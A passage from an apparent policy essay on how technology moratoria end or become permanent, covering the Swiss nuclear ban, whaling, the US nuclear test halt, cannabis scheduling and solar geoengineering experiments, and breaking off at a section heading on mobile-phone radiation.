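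The permanent ban may not last as long as the temporary one did. Worries about winter electricity and climate targets have led the center-right parties to favor nuclear power again. Their allies launched a citizens' initiative for a constitutional right to all climate-friendly electricity, and the government responded with a plan to change only the nuclear law, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland edges toward lifting ban on new nuclear plants*. On June 18, 2026, Parliament voted to lift the ban, according to News.at's *Schweizer Parlament hebt AKW-Neubauverbot auf* (2026).

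Opponents then forced a popular vote by collecting more than 131,000 signatures. Voters will decide on February 28, 2027, and the ban stays in force until then. Le News' *Swiss parties submit referendum to preserve ban on new nuclear power plants* (2026) reports that the country's winter electricity shortfall, about a fifth of winter consumption, will probably dominate the campaign. Opponents say reactors would come too late to help and would take money from renewable energy.

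The Free Democrats, who support lifting the ban, say voters could still vote on any specific plant if it is lifted (cash.ch's *FDP lanciert Ja-Kampagne zum Kernenergiegesetz*). However, there may be no plant to vote on. *Abstimmung am 28. Februar 2027* (2026), by the campaign group Nein zu neuen AKW, quotes the head of production at BKW, one of the three companies that applied in 2008, as calling new reactors unrealistic "under today's conditions" and putting the price near the top of a range of 10 to 40 billion francs.

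### How sunset clauses work in practice

The Swiss nuclear moratorium worked the way people usually expect a sunset clause to work, but legal scholars disagree about how often that happens. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, noted that statutes with an end date make up a significant part of the U.S. Congress's work. He favored them for newly recognized risks because legislators can act early and decide again once they know more. Kysar (2011) countered that sunset clauses don't tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. An expiry date only guarantees a decision, and legislators may use that decision to collect favors from whoever needs the renewal.

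Nobody appears to have published a renewal rate for temporary laws in general, and well-known American examples include both laws that lapsed and laws that became permanent. Congress let its ten-year ban on certain semiautomatic rifles lapse in 2004. In 1998 it imposed a three-year moratorium on taxing internet access, which it extended several times and made permanent in 2016. In 2001 it set sixteen surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act to expire after four years, and made fourteen of them permanent in 2006.

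*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* (Oh 2015) presents a model in which renewal depends on whether key legislators can accept the permanent law that returns when the temporary one expires. Suppose the deciding legislator prefers 4 on a scale from 0, a complete ban, to 10, no restrictions. If ending a moratorium would leave no restrictions, the legislator is 4 points from the ban and 6 from the unrestricted outcome, and so votes to renew. If a licensing system at 5 would take over, it is only 1 point from the legislator's preference, so the legislator lets the moratorium lapse.

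This helps explain why replacement rules matter so much. If a government writes sensible permanent rules during a moratorium, cautious legislators will find it easier to let the moratorium end. But the rules will not change the mind of someone who prefers 1 to 5. The Swiss parliament did not end its crop moratorium even though a licensing law already existed.

A sunset clause is most likely to force a real review when new information arrives before the deadline and enough legislators will risk letting the law lapse. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the government was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk under one of the remaining PATRIOT Act powers. Those powers came up for renewal in June 2015. The Senate missed the deadline, and the next day Congress restored the powers in a law that ended the bulk collection. They lapsed again in March 2020, and Congress has not renewed them.

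Someone also has to prepare the review. Texas gives most of its state agencies an end date, and since 1977 a commission with its own staff has studied each agency before that date. Legislators then vote on the agencies in separate bills, and they have abolished dozens.

Sunset clauses may also make restraints easier to adopt. In a 2015 study of bills from one Congress, Frank Fagan and Fırat Bilgel found that those with a sunset clause were more likely to pass. Legislators who doubt a moratorium may vote for it because they expect it to end. If they overestimate how often such laws lapse, they may vote for what becomes a lasting ban.

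*After the sunset* argues that temporary laws go on affecting behavior after they expire, even behavior that never depended on enforcement. A company that spent a ten-year moratorium building up other businesses may not return to the restricted technology when the moratorium ends.

### Why these moratoria ended

Unlike California's nuclear moratorium, all three halts could end without action by outsiders. The biologists called their own meeting, the White House and HHS wrote their own policy, and the Swiss moratorium expired on a set date.

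The people who control how a moratorium ends must also want to lift it. New York's environmental department controlled the state's fracking review and ended it by banning fracking. By contrast, the biologists wanted to resume their experiments, virologists had allies at the NIH, and Swiss power companies hoped to replace their aging reactors. These groups were small but organized, so lifting the halts did not take public anger like the anger over gasoline prices that ended the offshore drilling rider.

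Swiss voters decided directly on the nuclear moratorium, while American citizens had little say over the other two pauses. All three ended, so the public's role does not explain why some moratoria end and others become permanent. An exact deadline was not required either. The virus research pause ran more than two years over its planned length, and the biologists had set only an approximate date for their meeting.

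After a moratorium on a feared technology ends, one disaster, or even a suspected one, can be enough to bring back a stricter version. Restraints on nuclear power and virus research returned after Fukushima and COVID-19, although Fukushima was in another country and scientists still disagree about whether the pandemic began in a laboratory. Recombinant DNA research caused no known epidemic, so the NIH could keep relaxing its rules.

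## Lasting bans that have strong defenders

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) has kept commercial whaling under a moratorium since 1986, and the United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since September 1992. Both halts began as temporary and have hardened, but many governments and scientists want to keep them because they think the case for stopping is still good or has become better. A third ban, on mining in Antarctica, is part of a treaty that sets out how its members could lift it.

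### The whaling limit that stays at zero

The IWC's 1982 decision set catch limits at zero for 1986 "and thereafter" (reprinted in California Coastal Commission, 2010). It required members to consider other limits "by 1990 at the latest" but did not require them to adopt any. The American agency NOAA Fisheries still calls the moratorium "a temporary ban" on its page *International Whaling Commission*.

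Neither side has the three-quarters majority needed to change a catch limit. In 2018 Japan's fisheries agency counted 41 members for whaling and 48 against, according to The Japan Times (2018), and either side would need 67 votes if all 89 took part. So opponents of whaling could not impose the ban today if it did not already exist. The same rule also blocks stricter protection, and in October 2026 a proposed South Atlantic whale sanctuary fell four votes short, according to dpa's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart*.

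Keeping the whaling ban takes almost no work. The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule* (1998) explains that the members had agreed on no change to the zero limits that year, so they put new dates in the tables.

After 1982 the commission's scientists spent more than eight years developing a safer way to set catch limits, the Revised Management Procedure. It uses only past catches and estimates of whale numbers, and it sets lower limits when the estimates are less certain. If a stock appears to be below 54% of its pre-whaling size, the limit is zero. The scientists tested the procedure with deliberately bad data in computer simulations of a century of whaling. The commission endorsed it in 1994 but has never used it.

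The members never agreed on the inspection scheme they wanted in place before lifting the moratorium. The International Whaling Commission's *The 'moratorium'* describes twelve years of talks about observers, satellite tracking, DNA records and who would pay. In 2004 the chairman proposed a package that would have ended the ban on a set date and confined whaling to national waters for the first years. Some governments objected to any link between adopting the scheme and lifting the moratorium, although the scheme's only purpose was to regulate commercial whaling. In 2005 Japan put its own version to a vote and lost by 29 votes to 23. The talks stopped the next year.

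The demand for inspectors had become more reasonable since 1982, whatever else its supporters wanted, because new evidence showed that whalers had lied on a scale that would make any catch limit fail. In the 1990s Russian scientists revealed that Soviet fleets had falsified their records for decades, and later research put the unreported catch at roughly 180,000 whales.

### Japan leaves the commission

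The International Whaling Commission needs only a majority to pass a simple resolution, so its declared opinion can change while its rules stay the same. In 2006 Japan and its allies won a declaration by one vote. In *Closing Statement to 58th Annual Meeting International Whaling Commission*, Japan's commissioner, Morimoto, took it to mean that the moratorium was "no longer necessary".

In September 2018, members of the International Whaling Commission met in Florianópolis, Brazil, and voted 40 to 27, with four abstentions, for a declaration that reaffirmed the moratorium and made it the commission's job to restore whale populations to their pre-industrial levels. The next day they voted 41 to 27 against Japan's proposal to allow limited whaling of healthy stocks and make catch limits easier to change. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *67th Meeting of the International Whaling Commission (IWC67)*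 (2018) records Liberia's complaint about "blind adherence" to what was supposed to be a temporary halt. New Zealand replied that the commission was working properly and had set catch limits of zero.

Japan announced its departure that December. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2018) argued that the commission had never properly considered changing the moratorium, though it had promised to do so by 1990. Since July 2019 Japanese companies have hunted whales in Japan's own waters, under limits that the government says it calculates using the commission's unused method.

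By leaving, Japan also gave up its Antarctic hunt, which environmental groups had spent decades trying to stop. It had conducted the hunt under the treaty's exception for scientific research. In its last years as a member, Japan allowed itself about 640 whales a year for research. In 2026 it authorized commercial whalers to kill up to 412, according to WAMC's *Iceland may stop whaling* (2026).

Norway never accepted the moratorium and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland left the commission, rejoined with a reservation, and resumed in 2006. Together with Japan, they killed more than 44,000 whales between 1986 and August 2024, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency (2024), a campaign group. That is about 1,150 a year, compared with nearly 70,000 a year in the 1960s.

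At the International Whaling Commission's 2026 meeting in Hobart, Antigua and Barbuda proposed a resolution outlining a way to resume commercial whaling. *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026) reports that the resolution was withdrawn on the last day, leaving the moratorium in place.

### Which whales recovered, and what the ban contributed

Humpback whales that breed off Brazil numbered about 27,000 before whaling and about 450 in the 1950s. In 2019 the biologist Alexandre Zerbini and colleagues estimated that the population had recovered to about 25,000. Antarctic blue whales fell from roughly 239,000 to 360 by the early 1970s. By 1998 there were about 2,300, less than 1% of the original number. The North Atlantic right whale has barely recovered after ninety years of protection from whalers. Fewer than 400 are left, and ships and fishing gear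 keep killing them.

The commission had already banned hunting humpbacks and blue whales in the 1960s, so the moratorium didn't start those recoveries. The Environmental Investigation Agency credits the moratorium with preventing the extinction of several species, a stronger claim than these figures support. But the earlier bans were only partly effective, because the Soviet fleets ignored them. A complete ban is easier to enforce, since a whaler cannot pass off a protected whale as a legal one.

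Whalers mostly want minke whales, which are much smaller than the great whales and were never as scarce. The International Whaling Commission's scientists estimated that there were about 515,000 of them in the Antarctic, based on surveys between 1992 and 2004. The previous surveys had suggested 720,000, and the scientists could not tell how much of the difference was a real decline. The commission's own procedure for setting catch limits would allow some hunting even at the lower figure, so conservation alone no longer justifies a zero limit for every stock.

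Many defenders of the ban now rely on ethics instead. In Defra's *80th anniversary of International Whaling Commission*, a British government statement from 2026, the oceans minister Stephen Morgan calls commercial whaling "unnecessarily cruel". A crew shooting from a moving boat cannot reliably kill such a large animal at once. WAMC reports that the Icelandic authorities found some harpooned whales took up to two hours to die. People who think whales have a right not to be hunted will still oppose whaling even though there are half a million minkes.

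Whaling countries regard this as a change of terms, because the treaty's stated purpose is to conserve whales so that the whaling industry can develop in an orderly way. In 2018 Iceland's delegate called the opposition "whale exceptionalism", since the same governments allow people to kill other animals for food. That is a fair charge against anyone who eats factory-farmed pork, but it could equally be a reason to treat pigs better. Ethics also mattered from the start, and the commission's own history lists "differing attitudes to the acceptability of whaling" among the reasons for the 1982 vote. More of the justification now depends on ethics than it did then.

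### The nuclear test halt that presidents kept extending

The American halt to nuclear testing began in an energy and water spending bill. Senator Mark Hatfield's amendment applied to money from "this Act or any other Act", for 1993 or any later year, according to the Congressional Record. So unlike the embryo-editing rider, it did not need yearly renewal. The amendment imposed a nine-month halt, followed by just over three years in which the government could conduct up to 15 tests, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Testing Ban*. President George H. W. Bush reluctantly signed the bill in October 1992, The Independent reported.

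Defense Secretary Dick Cheney disputed the claim that a halt to American nuclear testing would discourage countries such as Iraq and North Korea from seeking nuclear weapons (Los Angeles Times, 1992). He was right at least about North Korea, which tested six bombs between 2006 and 2017.

President Clinton extended the initial halt several times and used none of the 15 permitted tests. From October 1996 the law prohibited underground testing until another country tested, according to the text on CustomsMobile, a site that reprints federal law. Under that wording, India's tests in May 1998 ended the legal ban, but the moratorium continued because neither Clinton nor his successors wanted to resume testing.

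They could wait because the weapons laboratories had found other ways to check the warheads. Each year technicians take some apart and look for signs of aging. In tunnels under Nevada, scientists use ordinary explosives to compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. At the National Ignition Facility in California, they fire 192 laser beams at tiny targets to briefly create conditions like those inside an exploding bomb. They put the measurements into computer simulations and compare the results with records from more than 1,000 American tests.

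The laboratory directors report to the president every year on whether a weapon needs an explosive test, and none of their reports has led to one. Their assurance is most reliable for designs that scientists have already tested. Each replacement part makes a warhead slightly more different from the version that exploded in Nevada, and fewer and fewer staff have ever taken part in a test. People who favor resuming tests worry that simulations could miss a fault nobody has thought of. The annual reports would be a good place to raise that worry, since the directors can ask for a test if they lose confidence.

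### The treaty and the statements since October 2025

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would permanently ban all nuclear explosions. It takes effect only after 44 named countries ratify it, and nine have not. The United States signed it, but the Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Ratification required 67 votes in favor. Russia ratified the treaty but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

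In October 2025 President Trump announced that he had told the Department of War to test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. In *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, a podcast on arms control, Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out that a different department conducts such tests, and that some people thought Trump meant missile tests. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, soon said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

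In February 2026, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said the United States would return to low-yield nuclear testing to match China and Russia (Tandon, 2026, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*). He accused China of a secret nuclear explosion on June 22, 2020. China denied it, and a Washington research center found no conclusive evidence. The organization that monitors the test-ban treaty detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test, but it can only detect explosions equivalent to at least 500 tonnes of TNT.

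In March another official, Thomas DiNanno, told senators that the government had not decided what a testing program would look like (Reuters, 2026, *State Dept*). He did not rule out underground explosions. The government has since set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn how to recognize a muffled nuclear test (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*). By October it was seeking reciprocal visits to nuclear sites with China (Atwood and Winkie, 2026, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns about a new arms race*). The United States does not appear to have exploded a nuclear weapon by then.

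Site visits would address Yeaw's complaint better than American tests. If China is cheating, an American test would not stop it and would give every other nuclear power an excuse to test openly. Experts told Losey (*Experts*, 2025) that American tests would let other countries catch up on nuclear knowledge. China has conducted 45 tests, far fewer than the United States, so it would probably learn more from its next one.

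### Antarctic mining and the year 2048

In 1977 the countries that run Antarctica under the Antarctic Treaty agreed to hold off on mineral exploration while they negotiated rules for it. They finished a mining convention in 1988, but Australia and France refused to join. The treaty countries instead agreed in 1991 to ban mining, and the ban took effect in 1998.

The ban on mining in Antarctica has no end date, although people often claim that it expires in 2048. The treaty's voting members can change it at any time if they all agree. From 2048, any one of them can call a conference to review it. A majority there could adopt a change, provided that majority included three-quarters of the 26 countries that had a vote in 1991. Three-quarters of the current voting members, including all 26, would then have to ratify the change. Mining could not begin without binding rules to control it. If a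 change did not take effect within three years, a country that wanted it could withdraw from the agreement.

### When permanence might be justified

The island republic's bacterium shows when a temporary ban should become permanent. At first, the bacterium had an even chance of bringing benefits worth 100, and a study that cost 10 was worth paying for. If research cuts that chance to one in twenty, another study could gain at most 0.05 × 100 = 5, which is less than its cost. If the chance is still even but someone invents a risk-free sponge that brings 90 of the 100, the bacterium could add only 10, and a study would be worth at most 0.5 × 10 = 5. In either case, the republic should make the ban permanent and stop studying the bacterium.

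Either evidence that confirms the feared harm or a good substitute for the banned technology can therefore justify a permanent ban. Whether the harm is irreversible also matters, as it does for a temporary pause. Because the estimates may be wrong, the public should also have reaffirmed the ban on current evidence, and there should still be a usable way to end it.

Evidence of past harm strongly supports the whaling ban, but most of it comes from whaling without effective limits. Nobody has shown that a small, well-inspected minke hunt would endanger the species. For nuclear weapons, the best-documented harm is radioactive fallout from open-air tests, which a separate treaty has banned since 1963. The main danger of new underground tests is that rivals would test too. That prediction is credible, given the American promise to match China and Russia, but no one can confirm it unless a country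 resumes testing.

Irreversibility is a stronger argument for the halt on nuclear testing than for the halt on whaling, because a country cannot unlearn how to build a better warhead, while a minke whale population can recover from a modest catch. Extinction would be permanent, though, which is a good reason for a lasting ban on hunting blue whales.

Both technologies have substitutes that their former users largely accept. Other oils replaced whale oil long ago. According to WAMC, whale meat consumption in Japan fell from about 200,000 tons a year in the 1960s to roughly 5,000. The moratorium restricted supply, but weak demand also contributed to the decline. Iceland canceled its hunts in 2024 and 2025 partly because they were unprofitable, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iceland resumes whale hunt despite growing protest* (2026). The laboratories' simulations substitute well for live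 tests of existing warheads, but less well for tests of new designs.

Governments have reaffirmed the whaling ban more often than the nuclear test halt. The 2018 vote on whaling was recent and clear, although members spent little of the debate on evidence about particular stocks. Governments also do not always vote as their citizens would. In a poll for a conservation trust in Antigua and Barbuda, 64% of respondents opposed commercial whaling and 68% did not know that their government supported it, according to OceanCare's *NGOs appellieren an Tropenparadies Antigua und Barbuda*. The US Senate rejected a permanent test ban in its only vote on one. The weapons laboratories seriously review each year whether the weapons need tests, but few citizens know about their reports.

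The test halt is easier to end. A president could order a test without a new law, and in 2017 the responsible agency estimated that a simple test would take six to ten months to prepare. The whaling commission has a formal way to lift its ban, but neither side has enough votes to use it, so in practice a country that wants to resume whaling leaves the commission. The whaling ban is still more open to reversal than New York's fracking ban, because scientists have worked out how whaling could resume, while New York's statute dropped the condition for lifting the ban.

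On balance, the test halt has a stronger claim to last than the whaling ban, but it still lacks a public decision to keep it. The whaling ban is easy to defend for depleted species, but for abundant minke whales its defense depends on the ethical argument. Governments that accept that argument should seek a treaty explicitly based on it, instead of keeping a promise of scientific review that they do not intend to act on. Iceland may take this more direct route, since its government plans to introduce a bill in spring 2027 that could permanently end whaling in its waters.

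### Whether the criteria only flatter popular bans

A skeptic could object that these criteria were chosen to fit whales and nuclear bombs. They are also loose enough to defend almost any ban. Ordinary airliners are a substitute for supersonic ones, and New Yorkers who cannot drill for gas can buy it from Pennsylvania. Almost every technology has done some harm, so a determined defender of a ban could claim that the evidence has confirmed the fears behind it.

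The best reply is that the criteria on harm and substitutes follow from the value of waiting for information, for any technology. Applying them can also lead to conclusions that a ban's supporters dislike, as it does for minke whales. But a substitute should count only if it gives the people who would use the technology most of what they want from it. A slower airliner is not a substitute for a supersonic one because passengers would choose the supersonic one for its speed.

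This reply does not remove the problem, because someone still has to judge how much evidence is enough to confirm a harm, and that person usually already has an opinion about the ban. Legislators can limit the bias by choosing the criteria when they adopt a moratorium, before anyone knows which side the evidence will support. They should also name a judge who has no stake in the outcome. The whaling commission agreed on a procedure for calculating safe catches, but left the decision to use it to governments that had already taken sides.

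## When a ban blocks the research needed to lift it

Before lifting a ban, officials usually want evidence that the technology is safe or that it works. The best evidence comes from ordinary use or realistic trials, and the ban stops or discourages both. A commenter on the 1973 supersonic rule warned the FAA about this lack of evidence, which can keep even a harmless technology banned indefinitely.

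### How a ban cuts off evidence

A ban can outlaw the trials needed to lift it. Geologists needed data from more British wells to forecast earthquakes caused by fracking, but England's moratorium stopped companies from fracking there.

Other bans leave trials legal but remove the reason to pay for them, since few companies will spend millions testing something they may never be allowed to sell. The FAA permitted supersonic test flights throughout its ban, but the X-59, which is designed to make a quieter sonic boom, belongs to NASA, which doesn't depend on selling aircraft.

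A long ban also drives experts out of the field. In 2012 the chemical company BASF announced it was moving the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business from Germany to North Carolina, because so many Europeans rejected GM crops. Students choose subjects with jobs, and laboratories put their equipment to other uses. If a government later legalizes trials, it may wait years for people who know how to run them.

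### How long weak evidence takes

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much delay a ban on trials can cause. Suppose legislators think a banned technology has a 40% chance of being safe, and will lift the ban once they are 90% sure. The odds of safety are the chance that the technology is safe divided by the chance that it is not. They start at 40/60, or about 0.67, and must reach 90/10, or 9, which is 13.5 times as high.

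Each result multiplies the odds that the technology is safe by the probability of that result if the technology is safe, divided by its probability if the technology is dangerous. Suppose a favorable field trial doubles the odds. Four of them multiply the odds by 16, which is enough. A favorable indirect study, such as a computer simulation, might multiply the odds by only 1.2. Fourteen of those multiply the odds by 12.8, so the legislators need a fifteenth. At one study every two years, the field trials would take eight years and the indirect studies thirty.

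This assumes that every result is favorable, but even a safe technology sometimes does badly in a test. Suppose a field trial goes well 80% of the time if the technology is safe and 40% of the time if it is dangerous. A good result still doubles the odds that the technology is safe, but a bad one divides them by three (20% against 60%). If the technology is safe, the legislators will now need eight or nine trials on average, or about 17 years.

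Good and bad results offset each other far more in indirect studies. If these studies go well 60% of the time for a safe technology and 50% of the time for a dangerous one, a good result still multiplies the odds that the technology is safe by 1.2, but a bad one multiplies them by 0.8. The legislators would therefore need about 130 studies on average, which would take more than 250 years. If the technology is dangerous, field trials will usually reveal that sooner too.

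The studies must also be independent of each other. Fifteen simulations that share one wrong assumption are worth little more than one.

### Cannabis in the strictest drug schedule

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five schedules. Schedule I, the strictest, is for drugs with no accepted medical use, and Congress put marijuana there provisionally. Roger Egeberg, a senior health official, had recommended keeping it there "at least until the completion of certain studies now underway", and the act set up a commission to study the drug. In 1972 the commission recommended that possessing marijuana for private use no longer be a crime. President Nixon rejected the advice, and marijuana stayed in Schedule I.

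Schedule I bars anyone from producing or possessing a drug except for federally approved studies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana* (2026). Anyone who wanted to test marijuana on patients needed the FDA's permission for the trial and a registration from the Drug Enforcement Administration. Until 2021 they also had to get the drug from a single farm at the University of Mississippi. The psychiatrist Sue Sisley and her colleagues had the FDA's permission in 2011 for a small trial of smoked marijuana in veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder. They treated the first veteran in 2017 and reported in 2021 that marijuana had not clearly outperformed a placebo.

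To leave Schedule I, marijuana needed an accepted medical use, and the DEA's five-part test for that required adequate, well-controlled studies showing that the drug worked. Schedule I's restrictions on research had helped prevent such studies, and in 2016 the agency rejected two petitions to reschedule marijuana partly because none existed.

Even without Schedule I, companies would have had trouble recovering the cost of large cannabis trials, because an ordinary plant is hard to patent. GW Pharmaceuticals, a British company with a purified cannabis compound to sell, did complete its trials and won FDA approval for an epilepsy medicine in 2018. Nobody appears to have counted how many studies the schedule prevented.

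Federal health officials eventually got around the missing trials by changing the test. In 2023 they recommended moving marijuana to Schedule III, using a new two-part test that gave weight to the experience of doctors and patients in states with medical marijuana programs. An FDA official later testified that marijuana "would not have passed" the old test, according to MMJ International Holdings' *DEA Marijuana Rescheduling Hearing Closes With Government Not Meeting Its Burden* (2026). MMJ is not a neutral source, because it is developing cannabis capsules through the FDA's approval process and would compete with state-licensed sellers. But the change of test did matter, because it let officials count decades of experience that states had produced by allowing what federal law prohibited. That experience is weaker evidence than a trial because doses and products vary so much.

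President Trump ordered the attorney general to complete marijuana's rescheduling in December 2025. At the signing, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. called the evidence anecdotal "because we have not been able to do scientific studies" (transcript quoted in MMJ International Holdings, *Kennedy's Own Words Raise Questions About DOJ's Marijuana Rescheduling Order*, 2026). He expected rescheduling to make those studies possible, whereas the old test had required them before rescheduling.

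In April 2026 the federal government moved state-licensed medical marijuana, and any marijuana products the FDA approves, to Schedule III. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Places FDA-Approved Marijuana Products and Products Containing Marijuana* (2026) lists research among the reasons. Scientists may now obtain marijuana from state-licensed suppliers without breaking federal drug law. They still need a special registration to study it, and the Congressional Research Service thinks this requirement may limit the benefit.

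A recovery clinic, two doctors, MMJ and others have asked a federal appeals court to reverse the order. In New Directions Addiction Recovery Services' *Petition for Review of Final Agency Action* (2026), they object that the government skipped the usual hearing and that doctors have no approved dosing instructions for these products. The second objection is strong from a patient's standpoint, but it stems from a lack of trials, which is also a reason to make research easier. The court will not have the final briefs until February 2027, according to Legal 500's *The Week In Weed* (2026).

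All other marijuana remains in Schedule I. The DEA held hearings in June and July on moving it too. In September the judge paused the case to consider a government auditors' report that found the FDA lacked formal procedures for evaluating drugs, according to National Law Review's *Marijuana Rescheduling Temporarily Paused* (2026). The parties had filed their final briefs by November 6, as Angell reported in *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* (2026). The judge still had to make a recommendation for the head of the DEA to review.

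### Experiments on reflecting sunlight

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example with fine particles in the stratosphere. In 2010 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a United Nations treaty, agreed that no climate geoengineering that might affect biodiversity should take place "until there is an adequate scientific basis" for it. They made an exception for small studies in a "controlled setting". The decision is not legally binding, and it does not specify how scientists should build that basis if they are not allowed to do research outdoors.

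Harvard's David Keith and Frank Keutsch planned an experiment called SCoPEx. A balloon would rise about 20 kilometers and release between 100 grams and 2 kilograms of material, most likely powdered calcium carbonate, the main mineral in chalk. The balloon would then fly back and forth through the kilometer-long, 100-meter-wide plume to measure how the particles clumped, scattered light and changed the air's chemistry.

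Sulfate particles, the most studied option, damage the ozone layer. Laboratory results suggested that calcium carbonate would do less damage, but it doesn't occur naturally in the stratosphere, so nobody knows how it would react there. The team warned on its website, The Keutsch Group, that computer simulations might "look too good" without measurements from the stratosphere, so the researchers were looking for drawbacks as well as benefits.

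Harvard's SCoPEx team never flew its balloon. It had planned a test flight for June 2021 in Kiruna, in northern Sweden, without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, and environmental groups objected. In March 2021 the project's advisory committee recommended waiting until the team had consulted the Swedish public, and the Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight. The researchers had suspended all work by August 2023. According to Shaw and Stock's *An Update on SCoPEx*, Harvard announced in March 2024 that Keutsch was no longer pursuing the experiment and that the team expected to reuse the equipment for unrelated research.

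SCoPEx was cancelled even though no law had banned it. The ETC Group (2024) called the cancellation "a victory for civil society", and in Geoengineering Monitor's *The HOME! Alliance celebrates the defeat of a high-profile solar geoengineering experiment* (2024), a coalition of campaigners objected to efforts to "legitimize" the technology. Opponents were less worried about two kilograms of chalk than about experiments making deployment seem normal and weakening the pressure to cut emissions. That fear is reasonable, but a safety review of the balloon could not have addressed it.

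Stopping the researchers did not keep particles out of the stratosphere. The American company Make Sunsets launches balloons of sulfur dioxide and sells "cooling credits". By 2025 it had reported releasing about 0.1 tonnes of the gas (Mathur, 2026, *Why blocking sunlight to cool Earth is becoming a global policy concern*). That total is fifty times the most SCoPEx planned to release in a flight, and the releases were commercial rather than part of a study of the ozone layer. Harvard's scientists had submitted their plan to an outside committee that could reject it. In *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* (2024), Jinnah, Talati and colleagues, who had served on that committee, argue that setting up standard or central oversight in advance can reduce conflicts over such experiments.

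In 2024 Tennessee banned releasing substances into the air to change the weather or the intensity of sunlight, and Florida and Louisiana did the same in 2025. Other governments are funding research. The European Union is offering €35 million for research on detecting such releases, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced about £57 million in 2025 for research on cooling the climate, including five outdoor experiments.

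Some research has gone ahead in the Canadian Arctic, where the British company Real Ice pumps seawater onto snow-covered sea ice. Snow insulates the ice and slows freezing, so soaking the snow helps the ice thicken. Real Ice has added about 50 centimeters to a small area, according to La República's *Científicos buscan recongelar Ártico y logran avanzar 50 cm. de espesor* (2026), and treated about 20 hectares in early 2026. The extra ice might last several days longer into the warm season, and ice reflects more sunlight than open water. Nobody knows whether the method would work over a large part of the Arctic, as Pare points out in *First experiment to thicken Arctic ice with seawater shows promise* (2026).

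Real Ice could test its idea when SCoPEx could not, perhaps because Real Ice works with local Inuit communities, while the SCoPEx team had chosen its launch site before the consultation its advisers wanted. Another possible reason is that seawater alarms people less than particles in the sky do.

### When the missing trials matter less

Other countries can supply some of the evidence. American doctors can learn from the babies born in Britain after mitochondrial replacement, even though Congress blocks trials at home. Relying on foreign evidence fails if every country waits for another to go first, or if the question is about local conditions, as it was with the faults under Lancashire.

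Models can also be decisive, especially when they reveal a problem. The Arctic Ice Project wanted to scatter tiny hollow glass beads on sea ice to make it more reflective, and tested them on a frozen lake in Alaska in 2017. In 2022 Melinda Webster and Stephen Warren calculated that the beads would absorb about 10% of the sunlight and could darken fresh snow, making the ice melt faster. The project closed in 2025, according to Demotivateur's *Elle répand des billes de verre sur un lac gelé d'Alaska*. This single indirect study lowered the odds far more than the factor of 0.8 in the example above, because it identified a specific physical flaw. It is harder to use a model to show that no other flaw has been overlooked.

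Some trials also carry the danger that the ban is supposed to prevent. The island republic could not recall its bacterium after a test release in one harbor, and a laboratory that makes a virus more contagious to study it has already created the hazard. Testing solar geoengineering poses a similar problem. In 2010 the climate scientist Alan Robock and colleagues argued that nobody could measure its effect on the climate without deploying it at full scale for years, because natural variation would hide the effect of anything smaller. SCoPEx was too small to show how geoengineering would affect the monsoon, though it could have improved estimates of ozone loss.

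More evidence may also change nothing, as the Swiss research program on GM crops showed. A legislator who opposes a technology for reasons other than safety will not vote to lift the ban, even if they are 99% confident that the technology is safe.

Keith now thinks solar geoengineering needs "trusted assessment of the science we already have" much more than new science. In *Solar geoengineering has no ‘showstopper’ risks, scientist tells New York panel* (2026), he says that 25 years of research have revealed few significant new risks and that the harms of modest use appear small compared with the benefits. The same month, the United Nations Environment Programme concluded that the evidence does not support the technology as a viable response to climate change and that major knowledge gaps remain. SCoPEx might have narrowed one of those gaps but would not have settled whose assessment governments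 should trust.

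## Whether bans and labels make a technology seem more dangerous

People who know little about a technology may judge its danger partly by what officials do about it. A ban, a safety limit or a warning label could then make people more afraid, and their fear could help keep the restriction in place. In experiments on mobile-phone radiation, people who read about precautions were slightly more worried on average. Experiments with GM food labels found little such effect, and opposition to GM food fell in Vermont after labels appeared there. None of these studies measured how dangerous people thought a technology was before and after a government lifted a ban.

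### How a precaution could sustain itself

Bayes' rule shows why it can be reasonable to infer danger from a ban. Suppose a citizen of the island republic knows nothing about bacteria and gives the oil-eating bacterium a 20% chance of being dangerous, or odds of 0.25. She thinks parliament would halt a dangerous bacterium 90% of the time and a safe one 30% of the time. When she hears about the halt, she multiplies the odds by 3 (90/30) to get 0.75, which is a 43% chance of danger.

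A microbiologist who sees a 1% chance that a product is dangerous would raise that estimate to about 3% after a halt, so the halt mostly changes the minds of people who know little. It doesn't change the mind of anyone who thinks parliament halts safe and dangerous products equally often.

Now suppose parliament renews the halt only because voters are worried. The renewal gives the citizen no new information about the bacterium. If she mistakes it for a new expert judgment and multiplies the odds by 3 again, her estimate rises to 69%. If she does the same after a second renewal, it rises to 87%, although nobody has studied the bacterium in the meantime.

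To show that this loop keeps real bans in place, researchers would need evidence for every step:

| Step | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| A restriction makes people think the technology is more dangerous | An experiment that tells some people about the restriction, chosen at random, and not others |
| People who see more danger want to keep the restriction | An experiment that changes perceived danger and then measures support |
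| Public support leads legislators to renew it | Votes that follow changes in opinion when other reasons stay the same |
| Renewal makes people see still more danger | Surveys of the same people before and after a renewal |

Most of the research concerns the first step.

### Precautions against mobile-phone radiation

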